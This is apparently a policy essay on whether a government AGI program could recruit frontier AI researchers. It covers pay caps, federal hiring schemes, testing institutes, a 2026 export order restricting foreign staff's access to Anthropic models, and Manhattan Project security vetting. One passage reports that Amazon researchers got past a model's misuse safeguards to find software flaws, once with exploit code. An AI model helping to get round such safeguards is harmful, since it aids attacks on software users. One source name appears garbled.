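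A government also has no shares to offer. The average Anthropic option lets its holder pay $2.91 for a share that sold for $83 at the listing, more than 28 times as much. Some early employees took ordinary pay for years because they hoped for this kind of gain, and Congress would not approve a bonus plan that could promise anything similar.

This objection is weaker for people deciding now. Anthropic is past that kind of early growth, and new recruits get shares at roughly today's price. They might prefer a guaranteed $5 million in cash to $5 million in stock that could lose half its value. The market could also shift in the government's favor. The four largest cloud companies plan to spend more than $700 billion on data centers and equipment this year, and 宁明亮Seerning expects pressure on researchers' pay if that spending slows or credit tightens. If the program began hiring during a slump,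 researchers' unvested stock would be worth less and rival employers would be more careful. Good researchers at struggling startups might be the cheapest to recruit.

### Whether rich researchers would work for less

The same stock that makes researchers expensive could make some of them willing to take a pay cut. Economists often assume that each doubling of a person's wealth adds about the same amount of satisfaction. The researcher in the example can expect $15 million over the next three years from her salary and unvested stock, while the program offers her $3 million over the same period. If she has $2 million saved, joining would leave her with $5 million instead of $17 million. If she has $40 million saved, it would leave her with $43 million instead of $55 million. Under this assumption, the $12 million loss would matter about a fifth as much to her in the second case.

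Many people may soon be in that position. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) describes thousands of employees with large gains. On the day trading began, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether many would leave. A government might do better to approach them after their main grants vest than to buy out those grants now.

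But wealth improves a researcher's other options as well as government service. Someone with $40 million can start a company, fund her own research, or stop working. In the staffing inequality, pay then counts for less on both sides, and purpose and restrictions count for more. A classified site with monitoring and limits on leaving might have to attract people who no longer need a job.

The refusals at Thinking Machines are also weaker evidence than they seem, because those researchers were not choosing between a fortune and a modest salary. By late 2025 the company was discussing new funding at a $50 billion valuation, according to Fortune (2026), and its founders could expect to become very rich if it succeeded. Several left within a year. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the January departures had "more to do with money than otherwise".

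Altman's case for OpenAI has the same weakness. He told his staff, who hold stock in the company, that "missionaries will beat mercenaries", but he also said on the podcast that everyone would do great financially if OpenAI succeeded. The refusals show that researchers may turn down a larger offer when they are already well paid and like where they work, but not that they would give up most of their pay for a cause.

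Every offer Meta made was a raise, so its campaign didn't test whether researchers would leave millions of dollars in unvested stock for a job with an ordinary salary. A government program that couldn't match lab pay would have to ask them to do that, and they could see from their colleagues' wealth how much they were giving up.

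## Government hiring schemes for AI specialists in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025 the American government has mostly avoided bidding against the frontier labs for staff. It has recruited engineers too early in their careers to earn lab salaries, and it has asked executives and outside experts for a little of their time. Britain has hired experienced researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind full time, at salaries that American law would also allow.

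### What American agencies can pay

Most white-collar federal employees are on the General Schedule, a national pay scale with adjustments for local costs. Pay on this scale is capped at the salary of an assistant secretary, $197,200 in 2026, but several exceptions allow more.

| Rule | Most it allows | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| General Schedule salary | $197,200 | Covers most professional staff |
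| Total pay in a year, with bonuses | $253,100 for most staff | The agency pays any excess the next year |
| Critical position pay | $253,100, or more if the president approves in writing | 800 posts across the government |
| Homeland Security's cybersecurity service | About $380,000 | Cybersecurity jobs only, in limited circumstances |
| Employees of contractors | No limit on pay, but the government reimbursed at most $671,000 each for 2025 | Agencies can make exceptions for scientists and engineers |

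For a small program, the limit on pay for critical positions is more political than legal. The rule sets no ceiling on what the president can approve, and its 800 posts would be more than enough for the few hundred researchers Aschenbrenner expects. But the money would have to come from an agency's budget, so Congress could stop it.

Conflict-of-interest rules may be harder to get around. A criminal statute bars federal employees from working on a matter that could affect their own finances or their spouse's. They can sell the asset, stay out of the matter or get a waiver, and up to $15,000 of listed shares is exempt. A researcher with millions of dollars in Anthropic stock could hardly stay out of the matter in a state AGI program, because almost everything the program did would affect the share price. Researchers can sell only shares they already own, so the conflict would remain if the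 lab let them keep unvested shares during a leave of absence.

Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, also argues in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) that pay caps, slow hiring and divestment rules make the government uncompetitive with industry. He wants Congress to create a separate hiring authority for "Highly Qualified AI Experts" and a part-time reserve.

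### Two-year recruits and part-time experts

| Scheme | Target | People | Pay | Service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Force | 1,000 in the first cohort | About 500 by November 2026 | About $150,000 to $200,000 | Two years, full time |
| AI National Security Strategic Reserve | None in its founding document | None at its creation in June 2026 | Not specified | As needed |
| Detachment 201 | None announced at launch | Four at launch in June 2025 | A reserve officer's pay, about $7,000 a year | About 120 hours a year |

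The Tech Force is the largest of these schemes. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal civilian workforce, launched it in December 2025. The Washington Times (2025) reported that about 1,000 technology specialists would speed up the use of AI in government, with projects such as modernizing data and digital services. More than twenty technology companies signed up as partners and agreed to consider the specialists for jobs after their two years in government.

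According to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026), OPM had hired roughly 200 people by May 2026, but only 10 had started work. About 60 were at work in June and about 500 by November 17, half the goal of 1,000. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said then that the program was "going really well". Nearly 90 people a month have started since June, and at that pace Tech Force would reach 1,000 around May 2027. Because recruits leave after two years, OPM would then need about 500 new ones a year to keep it at that size.

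Some of the delay comes from rules that aren't specific to AI. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, complained that onboarding people takes a long time even after the Tech Force has found them. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security program for cloud services, wrote on LinkedIn that the legal preference for veterans had made hiring difficult. FedScoop reports that his agency temporarily put him on leave because of the post.

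OPM has copied the format anyway. It launched NASA Force in March, and at the end of June it and the Pentagon announced War Force, which will recruit hundreds of engineers with skills in AI, automation and data systems, according to Jamison (2026), in *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative*. Tucker (2026), in *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation*, says the Pentagon promises these young two-year recruits a part in policymaking. That is a good offer for a 25-year-old who would earn $180,000 elsewhere, but the researcher in the earlier example would lose about $4.8 million a year by accepting it.

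The talent reserve is meant for more senior people. Its founding document is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5. Section 5(b) gave OPM 120 days, until October 3, to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government, who would help with AI security problems as needed. OPM could meet that deadline without recruiting anyone. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* notes that the memorandum does not explain how the government would create the reserve.

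In November 2025 the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* warned that in an AI crisis days would matter, while federal hiring typically takes months. It recommended a reserve corps of experts who already have security clearances. It also proposed "zero-hour" contracts, which commit people in advance but call on them only in an emergency, and a new or reformed authority to borrow staff from private companies. An existing law lets agencies borrow people from universities, nonprofits and state governments while they stay on their home institution's payroll, but it does not cover businesses.

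Small Wars Journal (2026) describes the reserve as novel and untested, and lists the time needed to get a clearance among its practical problems. But the headline of a July opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *Will Trump's AI talent reserve succeed where the last one stalled?*, implies that there was an earlier reserve. The piece also ran under a headline about where Biden failed, so it probably refers to the National AI Talent Surge, which President Biden began with an executive order in October 2023. The surge hired ordinary employees and kept no reserve, so it is only loosely a predecessor.

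Applications for AI-related federal jobs doubled in early 2024 compared with the same months of 2022 and 2023, and agencies had already hired more than 150 people, according to the progress report *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government*. Axios' *DHS hires first 10 AI Corps members* (2024) reported that the Department of Homeland Security planned an AI Corps of 50 and had made its first 10 hires by June 2024. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and the hiring effort survives mostly as a model for other groups. The consultancy BABL AI's *DHS Launches AI Corps with First 10 Expert Hires* mentions a 10-member AI group at the Secret Service, created in March 2026 and reportedly based on the AI Corps.

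The surge lasted less than fifteen months, which makes it harder for the government now to recruit researchers who would join for the sake of a program, because they have to believe that the program will outlast the next election.

Detachment 201 requires the least time of these schemes. The Army Reserve created the unit in June 2025 for senior technology executives, who advise the Army on technology. It made the first four members lieutenant colonels: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, who was then advising Thinking Machines Lab. Each serves 120 hours a year, for a total of 480 hours, or about a quarter of one full-time job.

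Part-time service changes the staffing inequality because reservists keep their outside option. Bosworth did not have to give up his job or his stock at Meta, so a little interest in the work was enough to make joining worthwhile. The drawback is a conflict of interest, since all four had ties to companies that could sell to the military, and Palantir already did. The Army said at the launch that it would keep them off projects that could benefit their companies. But an executive's advice is more likely to involve his employer's business when it draws on what he knows best. The AI reserve will have the same problem if it recruits people who work at the labs, and a strict rule would bar them from many of the questions on which the government most needs help.

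### Testing institutes in Washington and London

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the American government's main civilian group for testing AI models. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Its staff are federal employees, subject to the usual pay ceiling and conflict-of-interest rules. It still recruited Paul Christiano in 2024, who had led research at OpenAI on making language models follow human intentions.

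*Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in government, describes CAISI's achievements and insecure position. CAISI has voluntary agreements with the frontier developers and has evaluated foreign models such as DeepSeek V4. But Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI security gave its parent agency only a consulting role, and the memorandum of the same month does not mention the Commerce Department, which houses both. Some of the testing may move to the National Security Agency, though OpenAI and others in the industry have asked the government to keep it at CAISI.

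CAISI is also small. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024. If an employee costs $250,000 a year with benefits, the whole sum would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computers.

Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work and has hired far more successfully. It began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million. The investor Ian Hogarth later reported that his department employed one frontier AI researcher when he took charge that June. By the end of October he had a research team with 150 years of combined experience in frontier AI. By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff.

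Several of its leaders came from AI labs. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, had led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, came from OpenAI, and Christopher Summerfield, a research director, had worked at DeepMind and Oxford. Hogarth had a conflict of interest because he had invested in AI companies. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in any that built large general-purpose models or safety tools for them.

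Technical salaries at the institute ran from about £65,000 to £145,000 in 2025. At $1.30 to the pound, the top of the range is $188,500, slightly below the General Schedule's ceiling. An American agency could have paid as much without an exception to that ceiling. Britain's advantage must come mostly from something other than salary, although London researchers outside the frontier labs also tend to have worse-paid alternatives than those in San Francisco.

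The institute lets its staff test unreleased models from competing labs, which few other jobs allow. It has had a budget of about £66 million a year and priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion. Paying 100 people the top salary would cost £14.5 million, leaving most of the budget for experiments and grants. The institute publishes much of its research, which matters to scientists who may later want another job. The prime minister's office supported it early on, and the government let it hire at a speed closer to that of a startup than a ministry.

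The purpose of the work also attracts researchers. Many of them worry about what advanced models could do, and the institute pays them to find out. Christiano's move suggests that the same appeal can work in the United States. Researchers got all these advantages at once, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed, but together they were enough for some well-paid people to accept a large pay cut.

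Horizon reports that the federal government's civilian cyber defense agency lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. The White House's cyber office, which has a few dozen people, had recently lost some who worked on AI. The Pentagon can't accurately identify which of its jobs need AI skills, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI*. A recruiter who doesn't know which jobs those are will struggle to tell a good researcher what the work would be.

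### The Genesis Mission and the AI Force

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is the federal program that most resembles a Manhattan Project on paper, and it is large for public science. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, announced that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agencies had chosen 278 projects from over 5,000 applications. The money comes from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, and will pay for research awards, scientific datasets and facilities, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026).

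Most of the people are scientists who already had jobs at the 17 national laboratories, universities or companies. Contractors run most of the laboratories, as was the case at Los Alamos during the war, so the General Schedule does not apply to their researchers. Two dozen organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed agreements to cooperate with the mission in December 2025. The AI companies provide general models, and the scientists apply them to problems in fields such as fusion and materials.

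The order that created the mission calls for training scientific models on federal research data. A model that predicts how a material behaves can be very useful but need only a small fraction of the staff and computing power of a general frontier model. If all $5 billion went to the 278 projects, each would receive an average of $18 million, less than one star researcher at Meta reportedly receives in a year. The $5 billion is about 4% of the annual budget in Berg and Ho's smaller estimate for a national AI project.

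Thousands of scientists applied for government money to use AI through the mission. They did not have to leave their fields or move to a secret site, so their interest doesn't show whether AI researchers would. The mission's supply of scientists is also not secure. In an Ars Technica article that JL (2025) excerpted, critics warned that earlier cuts had disrupted the skilled staff and research programs on which the mission relies. Kovac writes that when lawmakers at the July hearing asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in delayed science grants, he replied that he didn't know the details.

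On September 19, 2026, Trump announced in a social media post that he was forming an "AI Force" to look out for the bad side of AI, much as he had formed the Space Force. In the same post, he promised a new AI czar and called fears about AI alignment (whether AI systems will do what people intend) a hoax. ABC News (2026) reported in *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'* that it was unclear what the force would do and that a new military branch would need an act of Congress. Graham (2026), in *Trump wants an ‘AI Force.’ What would that actually look like?*, found few details about its mission, authority or place in the government. Klippenstein (2026) writes in *Trump Announces New “AI Force”* that companies and experts quickly began to lobby over what it should become.

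In October 2026, the White House made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, its AI czar and gave him a task force that has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. The report is due in early February 2027. The AI Force is still only a proposal.

The comparison with the Space Force is not encouraging for recruitment, because the Space Force started with thousands of people who already ran satellites for the Air Force, and the military has no comparable group of frontier AI researchers to transfer. The president's view of alignment may also put off some of the people who would be most useful for spotting dangerous AI, because he dismisses as a hoax the worry that led many of them to the subject.

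### Who would build the model

Governments can recruit early-career engineers on two-year terms, part-time advisers, and experienced researchers who want to test models. They can also borrow staff from AI labs. Small Wars Journal describes an arrangement in which Anthropic AI specialists with security clearances work with the National Security Agency to evaluate and secure commercial models.

None of the schemes has tried to recruit people to train a frontier model. American policy is to rely on companies for that. In his June memorandum, Trump told national security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source systems, and allowed them to develop their own where a commercial one isn't suitable. The memorandum's section on talent is titled "Building Capacity for AI Adoption". The Tech Force's slow start is therefore weak evidence about a state AGI program, which would have a different purpose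 and probably much more money.

Some publicly funded institutes elsewhere have shown that a public employer can hire people who know how to train a large language model. Abu Dhabi's government-funded Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B in 2023 and rated it between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model, in 2025. Neither model matched the best of its time, however, and a program trying to reach AGI first needs the people who know what the leading labs have learned since they last published.

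The British institute is better evidence that such people will work for a government, but testing models is less demanding than building them. A tester can do valuable work with access to a finished model and a few good colleagues. A training team also needs specialists in data, chips and large computing clusters, who have to stay through a long series of experiments. That would be difficult on two-year terms and impossible at 120 hours a year.

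Some of the institute's staff might refuse to work on a government AGI project if they fear AGI more than losing the race to build it. Others might accept if they thought a single public project would be safer than several competing companies. Such a project could offer them the combined computing power and methods of all the labs, which would be even better access than the institute has, but no government has yet made a frontier researcher that offer.

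## The June 2026 order that shut out foreign staff at Anthropic

Many researchers who might accept such an offer are not American citizens, so a secret government program could not easily employ them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department briefly barred foreign researchers at Anthropic from using the company's newest models.

### The order and its withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both shared an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity.

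At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a license before letting any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, use either model inside or outside the United States. A source told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out*.

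Anthropic could not immediately check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding but said the company would obey. Anthropic could presumably have sorted its staff by nationality more easily than its customers, since American employers must check that each new employee is authorized to work in the United States.

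The dispute behind the order was about customers, and neither side accused an employee of anything. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws, in one case with code to exploit them. An administration official told Axios that the government had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to hold the models back (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*). Lutnick wrote that he feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models (Reuters, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Anthropic replied that weaker public models could find the same flaws.

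Still, the ban on foreign staff may have been at least partly deliberate. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a report in The Information that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees at American labs from frontier models. Industry objections had kept the idea out of an executive order President Trump signed on June 2.

On June 26 Lutnick partly relented and let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported. The new letter also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's from the license requirement, but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that it left the restrictions on Fable in place. For four days, a foreign researcher at Anthropic could legally use Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, but not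 Fable, the safer version that the company had sold to the public. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

While the ban was in force, Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that a control on the model could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Anthropic did produce a fix within the eighteen days, a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It's unclear how much the ban slowed this work, because the labs don't publish their employees' nationalities.

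The order also upset people inside the company, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. NDTV quotes an employee who asked when it would start to feel like "they don't want us to exist". Eighteen days is too short a time to show whether foreign researchers would leave over such a rule, but anyone on a work visa at an American lab now knows that a single letter can cut them off from their work within hours.

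### Who counts as a foreign person

Lutnick's letter relied on the idea of a deemed export. Under American export rules, a company that shows controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs these rules, gives a practical reason for this in its *Deemed Export FAQs*: working side by side in a laboratory is the most effective way to pass on technical know-how.

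The rules exempt citizens, permanent residents (green card holders) and protected refugees, so they mostly affect people on temporary visas, such as students and many recently hired researchers.

Some news reports missed that the order exempted green card holders. Fortune (2026) described it as covering Anthropic's non-citizen employees. IBTimes UK ran a headline saying that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, was locked out "Because He's Not American", although the article itself reports that he has a green card and was exempt. Anthropic's statement may have added to the confusion by using the phrase "foreign national", which in ordinary speech includes permanent residents.

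Lutnick's order was also much stricter than the usual rules because it required a license for every foreign person, whatever their country. Normally, a company needs a license to share technology with a foreign person only if it would need one to send the same technology to that person's home country, according to BIS's licensing guidelines.

| Researcher working in the United States | Usual rule for controlled technology | June 12 order |
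|---|---|---|
| Born in China, now an American citizen | No license | No license |
| Indian citizen with a green card | No license | No license |
| British citizen on a work visa | License only if an export to Britain needs one | License |
| Indian citizen with permanent residence in Britain, on an American work visa | Same as for a British citizen | License |
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | License if an export to China needs one | License |

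The fourth row follows from the BIS policy of going by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. Under the usual rules, a lab may employ anyone with the right to work in the country, but it may have to keep that person away from some of the work. University research intended for publication is generally exempt, but this exemption does not cover a frontier lab that keeps its methods secret.

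### Whether the order was legal

Lawyers doubted that the government could use export controls to stop customers from using a model remotely. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that customers type questions and get answers but never see the model's source code or its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In three opinions since 2009, BIS had advised companies that remote use of software isn't an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23.

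The government's case is stronger against employees who handle the weights. According to both the Harvard Law Review and Rozenshtein, giving someone the weights probably releases technology. A judge could therefore throw out the ban on customers but leave researchers who train models subject to a similar ban.

The government would still need to place the weights under export controls. The Biden administration wrote a rule that did this, but the Trump administration dropped it in 2025, so Lutnick had to act through a letter to one company. These "is informed" letters take effect immediately, without the public comment period that a new rule normally requires. A state AGI program would hardly need such a letter, because it could classify the work.

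### What a citizens-only program would lose

Classification would exclude more people than the June order did. Under a 1995 executive order, only American citizens can normally hold a security clearance, with narrow exceptions for people whose special expertise an agency needs. Green-card holders, whom Lutnick's letter did not restrict, could not routinely work in the kind of secure facility Aschenbrenner describes.

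Nobody has published how many frontier-lab researchers are citizens. The available figures mostly measure where people were born or studied.

| Figure | Who was counted | Date |
|---|---|---|
| About 70% foreign-born or foreign-educated | Leading AI researchers based in the United States | July 2023 |
| 69% took their first degree outside the United States | Researchers at American institutions with papers at NeurIPS, a top AI conference | 2019 |
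| 11 of 11 were immigrants | New recruits named in Zuckerberg's memo on Meta's new lab | June 2025 |
| 87 of 100 were still at American institutions | Researchers with first degrees from China who were at American institutions in 2019 | December 2025 |

The most quoted figure, 70%, comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, as cited by Just Security. It overstates what a citizens-only program would lose, because it includes immigrants who have become citizens and could include Americans who studied abroad.

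Suppose a program wants 300 leading researchers and 70% of them, or 210, are foreign-born or foreign-educated. If a fraction *c* of those 210 are citizens, the program loses

210 × (1 − *c*) people.

The program loses 105 of its 300 first choices if half are citizens, and about 52 if three quarters are. These fractions are guesses, but even the smaller loss would hurt because the program depends on a small number of exceptional people.

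All 11 of the hand-picked recruits on Meta's list had earned their first degrees abroad, seven of them in China. Eleven people chosen by one company can't represent the whole field, and some may have become citizens or permanent residents. But a state program would want people like them, since Meta was ready to pay them some of the highest salaries in the industry.

Researchers from China and India are the most likely to still be on visas, because American law limits how many green cards go to people from any one country each year. Applicants from these two countries often wait years longer than others with the same qualifications. The two countries also supply much of the field. In the 2019 conference sample, 27% of researchers at American institutions had first degrees from China and 11% from India.

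Most Chinese researchers who came to the United States have stayed. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) sampled 675 authors with papers at NeurIPS in 2019, of whom 100 had first degrees from China and worked or studied at American institutions. By late 2025, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. The 87 had stayed through visa restrictions, the pandemic and a series of espionage prosecutions, many of which collapsed.

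They might still leave if a national program shut them out of the best work. The study ended before the June order, and American companies and universities wanted to hire them throughout those six years. Only 41 of the 87 worked for companies, and 40 were professors, whose published research would be exempt from the deemed-export rules.

The ten who went to China also matter, despite their small number. One was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded the Chinese lab Moonshot AI in 2023. When Anthropic tested whether other models could find the software flaws in Amazon's report, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 was among those that did.

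New foreign researchers are harder to attract than they were. Sheehan and Zhuang write that a growing share of China's best researchers seem to be staying there from the start, though they call the data limited. Just Security gives a more optimistic figure, reporting that 72% of China-educated AI researchers now work at American institutions. That is hard to reconcile with the 2019 sample, in which 56% did, and with the trend since. If Sheehan and Zhuang are right, a program would find it harder each year to replace the foreign researchers it turned away.

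### Refugees and recent enemies on the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project used people who would fail a simple nationality test today. Enrico Fermi, who built the first nuclear reactor, was an Italian citizen, and the United States had been at war with Italy for almost a year when the reactor started up on December 2, 1942. The government classed him as an enemy alien until that October, and he needed permission to travel. Hans Bethe, who ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, came from Germany and had been an American citizen for only two years when the laboratory opened.

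In 1940 Army intelligence advised against employing either Fermi or Leo Szilard on secret work. It described Fermi as "undoubtedly a Fascist", though he had left Italy because its new racial laws threatened his Jewish wife. It described Szilard, a Jewish refugee, as very pro-German. Both judgments were wrong, and officials who knew the physicists' value overrode the advice.

In October 1942 General Groves drafted a letter asking the attorney general to intern Szilard as an enemy alien for the rest of the war. Secretary of War Henry Stimson refused to sign it. Szilard kept working at Chicago while Army agents followed him. Fermi got a bodyguard who could also watch him. For most of the foreigners, Groves settled for background checks and close surveillance.

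Britain had already tried keeping refugees out of secret work. In early 1940 security rules barred two refugee physicists at Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, from radar research, which left them time to think about uranium. That March they worked out that a bomb might need only a small amount of its rare fissile form. Their memorandum set off the British calculations that later persuaded the Americans to take the bomb seriously.

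Roosevelt and Churchill signed an agreement at Quebec in August 1943 under which Britain sent scientists to join the American project, about two dozen of them to Los Alamos. Frisch and Peierls both went. The scientists usually had to be British or American citizens, and the British made Frisch a citizen within days so that he could sail. Joseph Rotblat wanted to remain Polish, and the authorities waived the requirement for him.

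These refugees had hardly anywhere else to go. A Jewish physicist could not return to Germany, and Britain was sending its own bomb researchers to the American project. The Soviet Union was not safe either. The German physicist Fritz Houtermans moved there in 1935, and the secret police arrested him in 1937 and handed him to the Gestapo in 1940. For a refugee whom the project distrusted, the realistic alternatives were a university post or less secret war work in an Allied country. Groves could therefore risk insulting them in a way that a recruiter today could not.

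### What Klaus Fuchs adds

The main argument for excluding foreigners is the case of Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British mission in August 1944. He had joined the German Communist Party in 1932 and fled to Britain the next year. Britain interned him as an enemy alien in 1940 but later released him, and Rudolf Peierls hired him for bomb research in 1941. When he became a British citizen in 1942, he was already passing secrets to the Soviet Union. In June 1945 he gave his courier a description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was a close copy of it. By most estimates, espionage saved the Soviets one to two years.

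Groves asked the British whether they had cleared their people and accepted their assurance without investigating Fuchs himself. He later admitted that taking Fuchs was a mistake, but he did not see how he could have avoided it without insulting an ally. The British security service had known since 1934 of a claim that Fuchs was a communist. It gave the claim little weight because it came from the German consulate in Bristol, and Nazi officials had reason to slander a refugee.

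A ban on enemy nationals would not have stopped Fuchs, because he was legally British when he arrived. He would also count as British under today's deemed-export rules, which go by a person's latest citizenship. A ban on everyone born in Germany would have excluded him, but also Bethe and Peierls.

A citizenship rule would not have caught the spies Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, who were both American citizens born in New York. Hall, a young physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets an account of the plutonium bomb, as Fuchs did. Greenglass, a machinist in the Special Engineer Detachment, passed on sketches. Fuchs and Hall were both communist sympathizers with access to the design, and an investigator could have looked for those sympathies and limited that access.

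Fuchs's case is therefore a good argument that the Americans should have done their own checking, but a weak one for a citizens-only rule. The project gained far more from its refugees than it lost through Fuchs, at least judged by its aim in 1943, which was to have a bomb before Germany did. That is less clear if the aim was to keep the bomb from the Soviet Union. An AGI program meant to stay ahead of China would have to meet something like this second standard.

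### Vetting by access

The Just Security article recommends that labs keep their foreign researchers and vet each one according to what they can access. The labs would do this through technology control plans, which chipmakers and defense contractors have used for decades to decide who may see controlled technology and under what conditions.

| What the employee can do | Proposed check |
|---|---|
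| Ordinary work with no need for controlled information | Immigration status and government watch lists |
| Use unreleased models, or test models for weapons or hacking abilities | Review of contacts with countries of concern |
| Move the raw weights or turn off safeguards | Detailed questionnaire, examination of foreign ties and finances, continuing checks |

The middle level would follow a rule for arms exporters that covers regular travel to certain countries, business ties there, and continuing contact with their agents or citizens. The top level would borrow from the government's standards for security clearances. Labs would also log employees' prompts to internal AI models and the models' responses. Controlling who opens a file can protect secret information at an ordinary company, but it isn't enough when an AI model can produce that information on request.

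Some researchers would still need licenses. Each application covers one person, who has to stay away from the controlled work while it is pending. There are exceptions for citizens of some friendly countries but not for Chinese citizens. Under the stricter rules on weapons data, the policy is to refuse licenses for Chinese citizens, so a lab might have to exclude them from certain weapons tests.

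This plan is sensible for most of a lab's staff. It does less for a state AGI program, because the researchers the program most needs are those who train the model, and many of them would fall into the top level. The test of foreign contacts could also work almost like a nationality ban. A Chinese researcher who phones her parents every week and flies home for the new year has exactly the kind of contacts the arms rule covers. A reviewer would need to judge whether they made her a risk, and a cautious reviewer would reject her.

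Graded access also harms research. A program that sorted its staff into levels of access would bring back the divisions that the scientists at Los Alamos had fought against. A Chinese researcher who could discuss an experiment but not see its results would be less useful to her colleagues, and she would probably realize this.

The government has offered to help AI companies vet their staff. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump signed a week before Lutnick's letter, gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence officials until October 3 to form partnerships with willing AI companies to protect their technology. The memorandum lists "assisting with personnel vetting" as one form of help.

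This could solve a legal problem. Most frontier labs are in California, where an employer that hires an outside investigator to check someone's background must tell that person what the inquiry covers and offer a copy of the report. A lab can hardly do that with a counterintelligence file. The government could keep the file and give the lab only a recommendation on access.

The Just Security article presents the offer as a way to keep foreign researchers at work. But the memorandum does not mention foreign employees, and officials who had considered barring them could use the same checks to get them removed. A researcher might also object to losing access because of a file she can't read. For the offer to help recruitment, the government would have to publish its standards and let people appeal. Otherwise, a foreign recruit would have to weigh the risk of an unexplained refusal along with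 the job's other restrictions.

### The risk of spies against the loss of researchers

A program gains from admitting a researcher when her work is worth more than the expected damage from a leak. If her work is worth *v* a year, a leak would cost *L*, and the chance that she causes one in a year is *p*, the program should admit her when

*v* > *p* × *L*, or *p* < *v*/*L*.

Suppose a foreign employee's work is worth $50 million a year and the theft of the whole model would cost $50 billion. She is worth admitting only if the chance of a leak is below 0.1% a year. If the program limits her access so that the worst leak would cost $500 million, she is worth admitting at any risk below 10% a year. These figures are invented, but they show why it makes sense to check people more strictly when they have more access. The same calculation applies to an American, and nationality matters only to the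 extent that it changes the chance of a leak.

A government can threaten a researcher's relatives even if she has no sympathy for it, and officials in Beijing already restrict the travel of some AI executives' families. The German refugees on the Manhattan Project in 1943 also had relatives in danger, but the Nazis did not know what the refugees were working on, whereas today anyone can look up who works at a frontier lab.

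The possible damage is also greater than it was for the bomb. The Soviet Union still needed four years to get its own bomb after receiving Fuchs's description, because it had to find uranium and build reactors. Someone who stole a finished model's weights would need only enough chips to run it. The top level of access therefore deserves very strict checks, for citizens as well as foreigners.

But researchers who fail those checks, or don't want to go through them, now have good alternatives. In June 2026 they could have moved to another American lab, since the order named only one company's models. If the government applied such a rule to every lab, or merged the labs into one classified program, they would have to look abroad. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Paris and Abu Dhabi have well-funded labs.

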